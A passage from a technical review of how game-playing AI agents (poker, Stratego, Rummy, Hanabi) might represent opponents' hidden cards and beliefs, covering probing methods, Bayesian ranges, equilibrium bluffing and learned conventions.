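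3. **Decode before movement reveals the goal.** In a T-shaped corridor, a partner takes the same path to the junction whichever end it is heading for. If an earlier cue gave away its goal, the probe should find the goal before the junction. If there was no cue, the probe should be at chance, and a higher score means that information is leaking from somewhere else.
4. **Intervene.** Change the decoded destination while leaving the observation alone. An agent that uses this information should give up a landmark when the edit sends a partner there, and take it when the edit sends the partner elsewhere. An equally large edit in a random direction should not have the same effect.

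## Measuring what an agent infers about hidden cards and pieces

Some poker programs estimate what cards a player may hold using a calculation their designers wrote, so researchers know the estimate exists and have to determine what it implies about the opponent. Other agents have no such component, and any estimate of an opponent's cards must have arisen in training. Researchers studying these agents first have to show that the network contains an estimate, and that it goes beyond what anyone could work out by counting the visible cards.

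*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) shows roughly how much knowing the hidden cards helps in Gin Rummy. A search that dealt the hidden cards at random won at most about 26% of games against an expert program, but it won 85% when it could see those cards. The difference is an upper limit on what inference could add, because an opponent's play never reveals every card. The study's trained agents also won more than 26% of games, although the main one had no memory or opponent model.

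### Ranges and Bayes' rule

A range is a probability distribution over the private hands a player may hold. In Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards, a range covers 1,326 possible hands, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an agent thinks its opponent probably has a medium hand, and the opponent then bets. The agent assumes that this opponent bets with 90% of strong hands, 20% of medium ones and 40% of weak ones. Bayes' rule gives the new range:

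P(hand | bet) = P(bet | hand) · P(hand) / P(bet).

| Opponent's hand | Before the bet | Assumed chance of betting | Product | After the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 45% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Weak | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 30% |

The products add up to 0.40, the overall chance of a bet, and dividing each product by 0.40 gives the last column.

The result depends as much on the assumed strategy as on the bet. Suppose the agent's hand beats only weak hands, and the opponent has bet the size of the pot. Calling costs one unit for a chance to win two, so it is profitable only if the agent wins more than a third of the time. An agent that estimates a 30% chance of a weak hand will therefore fold. But if this opponent really bets with 60% of weak hands, the chance is 0.18 / 0.46, or 39%, and the agent should call. Its estimate is wrong because it assumed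 the wrong strategy, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly.

The range in the table is a belief about cards. It contains no variable for what the opponent believes about the agent's hand.

### What DeepStack keeps

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that beat professional players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in a study of 44,000 hands. Whenever the program has to act, it computes a new strategy for the situation using counterfactual regret minimisation, then discards it after one action. It keeps two lists of numbers between actions.

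One list is DeepStack's own range, the probabilities that an observer who knew its strategy but not its cards would assign to the hands it might hold. DeepStack knows its own hand, but it has to plan for every hand it could have. If it bet only with strong hands, for example, an opponent could fold whenever it bet.

The other list holds the opponent's counterfactual values, which are how much the opponent could expect to win by reaching this point with each possible hand. These might be a large gain for a pair of aces and a small loss for a seven and a two. DeepStack uses these values as limits when it works out its next strategy, so that the opponent can't gain by having steered the game to this point, whatever it holds, and DeepStack doesn't need to estimate which hand is likely.

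When DeepStack acts, it updates its own range by Bayes' rule and takes new counterfactual values from the strategy it just calculated. When a public card appears, it removes the hands that the card rules out from its range and looks up the counterfactual values for that card. When the opponent acts, it changes neither the range nor the values. Moravčík and colleagues state that the method never tracks the opponent's range, so DeepStack beat professionals without a running estimate of their cards.

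DeepStack does temporarily represent a range for the opponent during each calculation. It tries out strategies for both players, derives a range for each from those strategies, and passes both ranges to a neural network that estimates the value of every hand. A probe that read the opponent's range from this network would only recover an input. The range also describes an imaginary opponent who follows the strategy DeepStack is trying out. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network on about 11 million randomly generated situations with random ranges, so it didn't learn from real people's betting.

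### ReBeL's public belief state

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) present ReBeL, a program that keeps a range for each player, in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. They explain the idea with a simple game in which two players each receive one private card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise.

In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces their probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each of the 52 cards, 156 probabilities in all, and the referee chooses an action using the probabilities for the card the player really has. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can apply Bayes' rule and reach the same two ranges. The 104 probabilities in these ranges, together with the public actions, form a *public belief state*. No player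 has private information, so a program can search this version much as AlphaZero searches chess.

The two versions are equivalent only if each player's strategy is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. This is reasonable to assume in self-play. Against a person, ReBeL has no access to the person's strategy, so it can't compute the true public belief state.

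Brown and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose the second player takes as fact a search estimate that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. The second player may then always choose paper, and an opponent who knew this would always choose scissors. ReBeL avoids the problem by picking a random step of its calculation and assuming that everyone follows the strategy from that step. Averaged over these random choices, its play is close to equilibrium.

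The range ReBeL uses in a match is therefore not a best estimate of a particular person's cards. If that person bets with weak hands twice as often as ReBeL's calculation assumes, the range will give weak hands too little probability, and the method does not correct this error over later games. Playing an approximate equilibrium strategy only limits how much ReBeL can lose as a result.

The 52 probabilities for ReBeL's own card look more like a belief attributed to the opponent. When ReBeL holds a king, this range may still give the king a probability of 5%, because that is all an observer could infer from the betting. The range therefore differs from the information ReBeL has, which is part of what the agent-specific claim on the ladder requires. However, it describes what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the public actions and the assumed strategies, so it is the same for every opponent.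 If the opponent had misread the last bet, the range would not change. ReBeL also has this range by design, so its presence is not evidence that training produces such representations.

### Stratego with and without a belief network

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece in battle. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which learned the game through self-play without search or an explicit model of the opponent's hidden pieces. Its input includes the last 40 moves and the types each piece could still be. For example, a piece that has moved can't be a bomb, because bombs never move.

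DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that its opponents there were far below the top human level, and reports that DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship. Neither record shows whether DeepNash's estimates of hidden pieces were more precise than those in its input. A researcher would have to probe its activations to find out, which may no longer be possible for the original agent because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues, who had asked for a match against it, that the code no longer works.

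The agent Ataraxos has a separate belief network, trained on games that Ataraxos played against itself, where the simulator provides the true type of every piece. Before each move, the belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The search then tries each legal move in several of these arrangements. The network that chooses moves plays both sides for the next 39 moves, and the search estimates the value of the resulting positions. In total, it simulates 1,000 continuations.

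Sokota and colleagues measured what the belief network contributes by replacing it with uniform beliefs, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved its pieces at random within the rules. Uniform beliefs are roughly the Stratego equivalent of card counting. The table shows the agent's strength on the Elo scale.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
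| Search with uniform beliefs | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search with the belief network | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search with the belief network, no longer held close to the move network's choices | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The belief network adds 70 Elo points, or an expected score of about 60% against the version with uniform beliefs. The two intervals overlap slightly, and Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego. Still, this comparison directly tests whether the agent uses its beliefs, because changing only the beliefs changes how well it plays.

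The beliefs describe what a copy of Ataraxos would hold after making the same moves. Against a person, they may be wrong in the same way as the poker agent's 30%. To reduce this risk, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training, which should help it handle unfamiliar play. The search can also rely too heavily on a copy. It normally has to stay close to the move network's output. Without this restriction (last row), it exploited quirks in its simulated opponent that other opponents didn't share, and played far worse than with no search.

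With this restriction, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer could study its habits over the 20 games, and he knew it would not adapt to his. Superhuman play evidently did not require a model of the particular opponent.

The move network may also contain estimates of the opponent's pieces, but a probe for them would need careful baselines, because it could recover a good deal about both players' uncertainty from the network's input alone. Part of the input gives the probability that each enemy piece is of each type if the opponent plays at random. Another part gives the corresponding probabilities for Ataraxos's own pieces, calculated from the opponent's side. The input also records whether each piece has ever threatened an enemy piece, fled from one or passed up a chance to attack.

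There is weak evidence that the move network learns something beyond these inputs. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones during training, the agent became much weaker. They attribute this partly to the move network learning bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces. But they did not probe the network for these assumptions, and random arrangements are also weak in themselves.

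### Probing for a Rummy player's hand

Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, used a probe to look for an estimate of hidden cards in the network of an agent that plays two-player Indian Rummy. In this version of the game, each player holds 13 cards from a 52-card deck and tries to arrange them into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the face-up card from the discard pile, which the opponent sees, or an unknown card from the deck, and then discards one. The agent chooses its actions in a single pass through its network, with no search and no component for estimating the opponent's hand.

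Mohan recorded the 256 activations of the network's last shared layer at every decision in 6,000 games against three rule-based programs. Mohan then trained a linear probe to predict from these activations which of the 52 cards the opponent held, and tested it on games not used to train it. The two most important scores are AUC and top-13 recall. AUC, which Jaderberg and colleagues also used for capture the flag, measures how well the probe ranks cards in the opponent's hand above other cards. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's cards that are among the probe's 13 highest-ranked cards.

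| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall | Cards found, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% | 3.2 |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% | 4.8 |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% | 6.1 |

The probe finds almost twice as many of the opponent's cards as random guessing does, but much of that advantage comes from knowing where some of the cards are. At the start, an agent can rule out its own 13 cards and the card on the discard pile. At most 38 remain, so a random choice among them would find at least 34% of the opponent's hand on average. This kind of card counting accounts for 86% of the probe's advantage over chance in AUC (0.210 of 0.244) and a little over half of its advantage in top-13 recall.

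Mohan suggested, based on the remaining gap of 9.9 percentage points in recall, that the network had learned to extract information from the opponent's draws and discards. This is plausible, but card counting is too weak a baseline to show that the network infers anything. Card counting gives the same probability to every card that could be in the opponent's hand, including cards the agent has seen the opponent pick up. If the opponent took the seven of hearts from the discard pile and hasn't discarded it since, that card is certainly in its hand. Separate parts of the network's input list the cards the opponent has picked up this way and the cards it has discarded.

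A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an opponent holds 13 cards, and card counting leaves 30 candidates, three of which the opponent visibly picked up and kept. Guessing from card counting alone would identify 43% of the hand on average. Including the three known cards and guessing the other ten from the remaining 27 would identify 52%. This gain of about 8 points requires only remembering which cards the opponent visibly took and kept. The real gain depends on how often opponents took face-up cards, and a fairer baseline would account for those cards.

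The linear probe trained on Mohan's activations therefore needs to be compared with the same probe trained on the raw input and on an untrained network's activations. The raw-input probe could learn to raise the probability of a card the opponent picked up and lower the probability of one the opponent discarded. It could even learn that someone who takes the seven of hearts is likely to have the six or the eight. A researcher could also score the probes only on cards the opponent has never been seen picking up. If the trained network's probe did better on those cards, that would be much stronger evidence of inference.

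Any such inference may also come partly from imitation. Before reinforcement learning, Mohan trained the network to imitate 10,000 games played by a program that explicitly tracks its opponent's draws and discards. Mohan also trained an agent without the imitation stage, and it eventually played about as well. Running the same probe on that agent would show whether reinforcement learning alone can produce the result.

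Even with a better baseline, the probe would show only that the information is decodable. To test whether the agent uses it, a researcher could take a position where discarding the seven of hearts is tempting and change the activations so that the probe places the six and eight of hearts in the opponent's hand. An agent that uses the estimate should become less likely to discard the seven, while an equally large change for two unrelated cards should make little difference. Mohan reports no such test.

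In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained a "belief-aware" agent for the card game Skyjo by having it predict who would win and where each player would finish. It won up to 75.3% of its games against a version without these extra predictions. Because the predictions concern results, the improvement does not show that the network represents hidden cards. Skyjo players also don't know their own face-down cards, so their choices can't reveal them. A probe that predicted these cards better than chance would be detecting a form of card counting.

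### Winning chances in a poker network

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, looked for beliefs in a network that reads records of poker games. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer to fill in missing parts of over two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The players were simple programs that varied randomly in style, for example in how often they raised or bluffed. The network learned to predict the records without having to win games itself.

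Kamel and colleagues then hid everyone's private cards except player one's and trained a non-linear probe to predict player one's equity, the chance of winning the hand. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity estimates from simulations, so they account for about 35% of the variation in those estimates.

This suggests that the activations contain information about the strength of player one's hand. It is weak evidence that they contain information about the opponents, because player one's cards and the public cards were in the input. A pair of aces is a strong starting hand whatever the other players hold, so a network that ignored every bet could produce a positive correlation. The information was also easiest to read in the early layers, close to the input. This is consistent with a network that registers strong cards, although it doesn't rule out some use of the betting.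 Kamel and colleagues do not compare the result with those from the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect beliefs about hidden cards. If b(s) is the probability of a hidden state s, such as a particular set of private cards, and v(s) is the chance of a future event F in that state, then

P(F | h) = Σ b(s) · v(s), summed over all hidden states,

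where h is the record so far. From this they conclude that a network which predicts the next item correctly must carry at least as much information as the full distribution over hidden states. The conclusion is too strong. Take the range from the earlier example, with 45% strong hands, 25% medium and 30% weak, and suppose the opponent would call a raise with 80% of strong hands, 40% of medium ones and no weak ones. The chance of a call is 46%. A range of 50% strong, 15% medium and 35% weak gives the same 46%, so a network could predict the call correctly without distinguishing the two ranges. Predicting many different events would require more of the range, but how much a trained network really stores has to be measured.

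Kamel and colleagues leave extracting the network's beliefs about hidden cards to future work. Their generated hands would suit the task well because the programs that played them follow known rules, so a researcher could simulate many deals and calculate an opponent's true range after any sequence of bets. The experiment would change only the opponent's betting and keep player one's cards and the public cards fixed. If the network infers hidden cards, the decoded range should shift towards strong hands after a raise from a cautious program, and shift less after the same raise from one that often bluffs.

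## Judging whether a bluff shows a model of the opponent's beliefs

Kuhn poker, a game small enough to solve by hand, shows that a program can bluff well without representing its opponent's beliefs. A bluff does seem to involve those beliefs, whereas a range describes the cards a player may hold. Someone who bets with a weak hand hopes that the opponent will take it for a strong one and fold, so the bet looks like an attempt to plant a false belief.

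### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced poker to two players and three cards, now usually called the jack, queen and king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player can bet one more chip or check (decline to bet). After a check, the second player can check or bet. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

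Players should obviously never call a bet with the jack or fold the king. The first player also gains nothing by betting the queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. The harder decisions are how often the first player should bluff with the jack and how often the second player should call with the queen.

Suppose the first player bets a fraction j of jacks and a fraction k of kings. A second player who has the queen and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its expected value is

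V(call) = 2 · j/(j + k) − 2 · k/(j + k).

This equals −1 when k = 3j. For example, if the first player bets 60% of kings and 20% of jacks, one bet in four is a bluff, and calling is worth 2 × ¼ − 2 × ¾ = −1. The second player then expects to lose 1 chip whether she calls or folds. She should always call if more than a quarter of the bets are bluffs, and always fold if fewer are.

Her calls have to balance the first player's choice in the same way. Checking with the jack loses 1 chip. Betting it wins 1 if she folds the queen, and loses 2 if she calls with the queen or has the king. If she calls with a fraction c of her queens, then

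V(bet the jack) = ½ · (−2) + ½ · [(1 − c) · 1 + c · (−2)] = −1 + ½(1 − 3c).

Betting and checking are equally good when c is one third. In equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

Kuhn found that the first player can bet any share of his kings, including none, as long as he bets a third as many of his jacks and adjusts his later calls with the queen to match. A first player who never bluffs can therefore be playing as correctly as one who bluffs with a third of his jacks, so whether he bluffs doesn't show whether he thinks about his opponent's beliefs. The right amount of bluffing also depends on the stakes. If the bet is half the initial stake, the first player should bet every king and one jack in five. If it is twice the initial stake, neither player needs to bluff.

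### How training finds the frequencies

Counterfactual regret minimisation can learn this equilibrium through self-play. For each decision point, such as holding the queen and facing a bet, the program keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the program's strategy at the time. The program then chooses actions with positive totals more often. Kuhn poker has 12 decision points with two actions each, so the program needs 24 totals.

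When a player holding a queen faces a bet, calling is worth 3 chips more than folding against a jack and 1 chip less against a king. Each of these deals comes up one time in six, so the gap between the program's running totals for calling and folding changes each round by (3j − k)/6, where j and k are the fractions of jacks and kings that the first player bets. If the first player bets 60% of kings and 30% of jacks, the gap moves by 0.05 in favour of calling, and the program will tend to call more often. For a first player holding a jack, the gap between betting and checking changes by (1 − 3c)/6, where c is the fraction of bets that the queen calls. Once c exceeds a third, this change is negative and the program bluffs less. The frequencies may overshoot in both directions, but Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium in any two-player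 zero-sum game.

None of the 24 totals represents what a player believes. The program doesn't calculate the probability that a bet comes from a jack, which would be j/(j + k), because the update needs only 3j − k. The totals for the jack depend on how often a player holding the queen calls, not on why the player calls.

### The case for a belief model

Even so, these frequencies work only because of what an opponent can infer from a bet. 3j − k is positive exactly when the probabilities given by Bayes' rule make calling worthwhile, so the update includes the second player's inference without the division. If the second player always called with the queen, whatever the bet implied, every bluff would lose money on average. Facebook AI (2019), which helped to develop the poker program Pluribus, likewise says that a player's best strategy depends on how opponents perceive that player's behaviour.

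A table can store the result of this inference separately for each situation, but a neural network that plays a larger game has to generalise and may learn the inference itself. For instance, a network that plays Kuhn poker with many bet sizes might learn the formula for the right bluffing rate instead of a list of rates. If its opponents differ in what they have seen, the network might do best by estimating how strong its hand looks to each of them. This estimate would be much closer to a representation of another player's belief.

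A modified version of Kuhn poker could test for it. Suppose a lamp gives a clue to the first player's card. A red light is three times as common with the king as with the jack, a green light is equally common with both, and a blue light is three times as common with the jack. The first player always sees the lamp. A screen sometimes hides it from the second player, and both players know when it does. To leave a second player with the queen indifferent, the first player should bluff at these rates:

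| Lamp | Jacks bet for each king bet, if the second player sees the lamp | The same ratio if the screen hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1/3 |
| Green | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 1/9 | 1/3 |

These are ratios of betting rates, so 1 means betting jacks as often as kings. When the lamp is red and visible, the second player has reason to expect a king, so the first player can bluff more often. When a screen hides the lamp, its colour doesn't affect what the second player believes.

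An agent trained on all six cases could learn a separate bluffing frequency for each. The researcher should therefore leave the case of a blue lamp behind the screen out of training and test the agent on it afterwards. An agent that represents what the second player has seen should bluff more with a blue lamp when the screen is up. The size of the increase matters less than its direction, because behind the screen only the average bluffing frequency over the three colours has to be one third.

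Activation patching would add a stricter check. Copying the activations that record a raised screen into a run without one should reduce bluffing under a red lamp, increase it under a blue lamp and leave it about the same under a green one. This result could still reflect a behaviour rule if the agent has learned to ignore the lamp when it sees a screen. To test for that, researchers could vary how the second player misses the signal, for example by having her arrive late, and check whether the same activations control the bluffing each time.

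### How developers describe their programs' bluffs

Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes its three components. One computes a strategy for the whole game, another works out finer details during play, and a third repairs weaknesses that opponents have found. They search for a strategy that is hard to beat, and none needs an estimate of what an opponent believes. In *Communications of the ACM*, Sandholm rejects the idea that bluffing is psychological and calls it "a mathematical phenomenon that automatically emerges in the output of these algorithms". The evidence for his view, as in Kuhn poker, is the design of the algorithms. That design shows that bluffing doesn't require a model of the opponent's beliefs, but a network trained by other means could still have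 one.

His co-developer Noam Brown used more psychological language about Pluribus, which plays six-player hold'em. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Brown says that the program "knows" its opponents would fold if it bet only with good hands. The paper on Pluribus describes a calculation that would lead it to bluff. Like DeepStack, Pluribus keeps a range for its own hand and plans for every hand it might hold, so its designers built in a description of what its play reveals about its hand.

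The search also lets each player continue with the strategy from self-play or with a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus bluffed too much, for example, it would do worse in the search against opponents who called more often. Pluribus can therefore account for how opponents might respond without representing the beliefs behind their responses. It also doesn't adapt to the people it plays.

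Against groups of five professionals, Pluribus won an average of 48 big blinds (a big blind is one of the compulsory bets) per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25. This is evidence of strong play, but little evidence of how the program produces its bluffs. Carnegie Mellon University illustrated its announcement with one "massive bluff" that worked. A single successful bluff is weak evidence that the program models its opponents' beliefs, since opponents would sometimes fold to a program that bet at random. One professional, Darren Elias, said that the program's main strength was mixing its strategies, which fits an explanation of its bluffs based on how often it takes each action.

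Perolat and colleagues are more careful about the Stratego agent DeepNash. They say that they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe its play as a human observer might. Its training changes the probability π(a) of an action according to

dπ(a)/dτ = π(a) · [Q(a) − Σ π(b) · Q(b)], summed over all actions b,

where τ is training time and Q(a) is the action's expected reward, adjusted to keep the strategy close to a reference version. An action that does better than average becomes more common. As in regret minimisation, the rule has no term for the opponent's beliefs, although the network that learns from it could develop one.

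"Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" presents three bluffs by DeepNash from games against people. In the first, DeepNash used a Scout, a weak piece, to chase the opponent's 8 as if the Scout were a 10, the strongest piece. The opponent attacked it with the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy. In the second, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent apparently read as a bluff, and the opponent lost an 8 attacking it. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might move a Spy. This helped it capture a 5 a few moves later.

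These are selected examples, and the researchers inferred the opponents' beliefs from their moves. A more informative test would replace the Scout with a real 10 and compare how often DeepNash gives chase. Another test would mark the Scout as already revealed. If the chase stopped, the network would be using information about what the opponent knows. But DeepNash receives that information directly, because its input includes what is publicly known about its own pieces. It could also have learned only that revealed Scouts lose when they chase an 8.

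Perolat and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that DeepNash assigns value to keeping its pieces hidden. In one game it had lost a 7 and an 8, but the opponent had revealed several strong pieces while DeepNash's remained hidden. Its value network gave the position 0.403, which corresponds to about a 70% chance of winning. Comparing this with the network's value for the same position with DeepNash's pieces revealed would show how much the estimate depends on what the opponent doesn't know.

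### Training agents to represent beliefs about beliefs

Some researchers build these representations into their agents. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) gave each agent two memory networks, one trained on reward and the other to predict hidden facts. During training, the agent also received the other player's observations. It ran its own belief network on them to estimate what it would have believed in the other player's place, then learned to predict that estimate from its own observations. This is close to simulation theory, because the agent used its own belief network as a model of the other player's.

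One of their games shows why a player may need more than a single guess about what another player believes. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the first player can open a door or listen. Half the time, a first player who listens hears a growl and learns which door to avoid. The second player hears whether there was a growl, but not where it came from, and has to predict whether the first player will open a door.

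Moreno and colleagues represented the first player's belief by sampling possible locations for the tiger. A single sample is "left" half the time whether or not there was a growl, so it can't show whether the first player knows where the tiger is. Ten samples all agree after a growl, but after silence they all agree only about once in 500 times. Agents solved the game when trained with ten samples but not with one. They could also have solved it with a simple rule, "a growl means the first player will open a door", but the researchers prevented this by giving the policy only the samples. The result shows that the agent can use such beliefs when it has no alternative.

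They also used Running with Scissors, a gridworld version of rock-paper-scissors. Two players collect items, see only a small area around themselves and score according to what each has collected. Agents trained to predict these hidden collections earned more than agents trained on reward alone, and more than those trained to predict the opponent's actions and observations. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because the collections determine the score, while much of what an opponent sees is irrelevant.

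Agents with beliefs about the opponent's beliefs earned even more on average than agents that predicted only the collections. This advantage disappeared when Moreno and colleagues trained these nested beliefs with one sample instead of ten. Both versions had the extra component, so the comparison suggests that the quality of the beliefs mattered, not just the size of the network.

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward agents for predicting what others believe. Each agent has a layer trained to state facts about the world, such as which landmark is the target. It also predicts the contents of this layer in every other agent. Its total reward is

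r = r_task − λ · (average error in predicting the agents' beliefs),

where λ sets the importance of the predictions. An agent can therefore gain by moving to places where it can observe others, as well as by predicting better from what it already sees.

The test has two cooperating agents and an adversary on a field with two landmarks. The cooperating agents receive information about their distance from the target, while the adversary has to infer the target from their movements. The table shows average rewards over five training runs.

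| Training | Cooperating agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No belief training | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| All agents learn facts about the world | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Cooperating agents also predict others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary also predicts others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Each side did better when it received the prediction reward. The cooperating agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which could mislead the adversary, and the adversary moved more decisively when it had the reward. The results come from one simple game, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary. A useful control would reward agents for predicting others' movements, since any reward for paying attention to other agents might help.

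The agents could also predict many of the others' beliefs without distinguishing them from their own. The network starts from the agent's own belief and adds a correction for each other agent. If the corrections are zero, it predicts that the other agents share that belief, which is often right when all the agents have learned the truth. The network's accuracy when the adversary is mistaken or uncertain would be a better measure than reward.

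Both studies show that training agents to represent others' beliefs can improve their play, but neither shows that such representations emerge from play alone, because learning them is part of the training objective. Oguntola and colleagues describe their approach as the reverse of training on a task and hoping that theory of mind develops.

Moreno and colleagues' agents trained on reward alone could be used to test whether a representation of the opponent's beliefs emerges from learning to win. These agents also have belief models, but the models' errors don't change the memory networks, so the models work as probes. A researcher could use these probes to decode an opponent's beliefs in episodes where they differ from the agent's own. If the probes decode these beliefs more accurately than the raw-input and untrained-network baselines, learning to win has probably made the opponent's beliefs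 easier to decode from the agent's memory.

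## Separating conventions from models of a partner's beliefs in Hanabi

Unlike a bluff, a hint in the cooperative card game Hanabi works best when the other player draws the right conclusion from it.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour, from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner can see them. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns a token. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that doesn't fit. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, or zero if it loses all three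 lives.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to tell players the colour and rank of every card they need. Good players therefore give hints that convey more than their literal content.

Suppose no red cards are on the table or in view, and a player learns from a hint that her second card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if she takes the hint literally, the card has a 30% chance of being playable. But her partner chose this hint over others. If he would give it 80% of the time when the card is a 1 and 10% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 0.24 / 0.31, or 77%. One hint is enough if she makes this inference; otherwise he will probably have to use another token to tell her the rank.

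*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) concludes that predicting whether a partner will play a card requires estimating both what the partner believes and how the partner makes decisions. Partners who have trained together may have the easier option of sharing a code.

### How self-play produces private codes

A convention is a regularity between partners that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pair for whom hinting green also means that the partner's rightmost card is playable. Another pair might use yellow for the same purpose.

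Such a code can start by accident. If one copy of an agent hints green slightly more often when the rightmost card is playable, the other copy gains by playing that card after a green hint. This makes the green hint more useful, and training strengthens both habits. In another training run, the same thing may happen with yellow. When agents from the two runs are paired, the agent from the first run hints green and its partner doesn't play the card. If the first agent later hints yellow only to identify yellow cards, its partner plays its rightmost card and may lose a life.

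Bard and colleagues found codes like these in agents from separate runs of the same self-play method. One agent used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard. Its partner, a copy of itself, discarded that card after 37% to 45% of colour hints, compared with about 10% of turns overall. Another agent used the hint's colour to indicate which card to play. If these two agents were paired, the first might discard cards when the second was trying to get others played.

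The ten best agents from this method each scored at least 20 when playing with copies of themselves. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored almost zero with all the others. The scoring rule exaggerates the drop, because a team that plays 15 cards correctly and then loses its third life scores zero. Still, the agents clearly could not interpret each other's hints.

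Agents trained with a different method, Rainbow, learned nearly the same code in every run. They mostly hinted ranks, typically to show that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because these agents could remember only the last action, which left them few codes to choose from. Good cross-play may therefore show only that two agents learned the same code, so it is weak evidence that either models its partner.

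### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to remove arbitrary codes during training. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so they score 1 with their own copies but usually fail with agents from other runs. Strangers cannot agree on one of the nine, and choosing among them at random scores an average of only 0.11. Their best choice is the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that differs from all the others.

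Other-Play trains an agent to maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the names of the colours for one of the players at the start of every game. A hint that one player gives as green may reach the other as blue, so "green means play the rightmost card" stops working.

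Other-Play greatly improved cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) later reported that agents trained with SAD, a self-play method, averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play agents averaged 24.14 and 21.77.

But the Other-Play agents still relied on conventions. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), they tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and their partners often play it without knowing its colour. Shuffling the colours doesn't disturb this convention. The researchers also trained agents to prefer colour hints by giving them an extra reward of 0.25 for each one early in training. Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 points with these partners. Other-Play makes separately trained agents more likely to share conventions, but it doesn't teach them to interpret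 unfamiliar ones.

### Tracking what both players can infer

Some programs keep an explicit estimate of what each hint reveals. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) give both players a shared *public belief* about the hidden cards, based only on public information, like ReBeL's public belief state in poker.

Before each turn, a network that sees only the public information chooses a rule for the acting player, such as "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard". The acting player looks at the partner's hand and follows the rule. Both players know the rule, so they can update the public belief by

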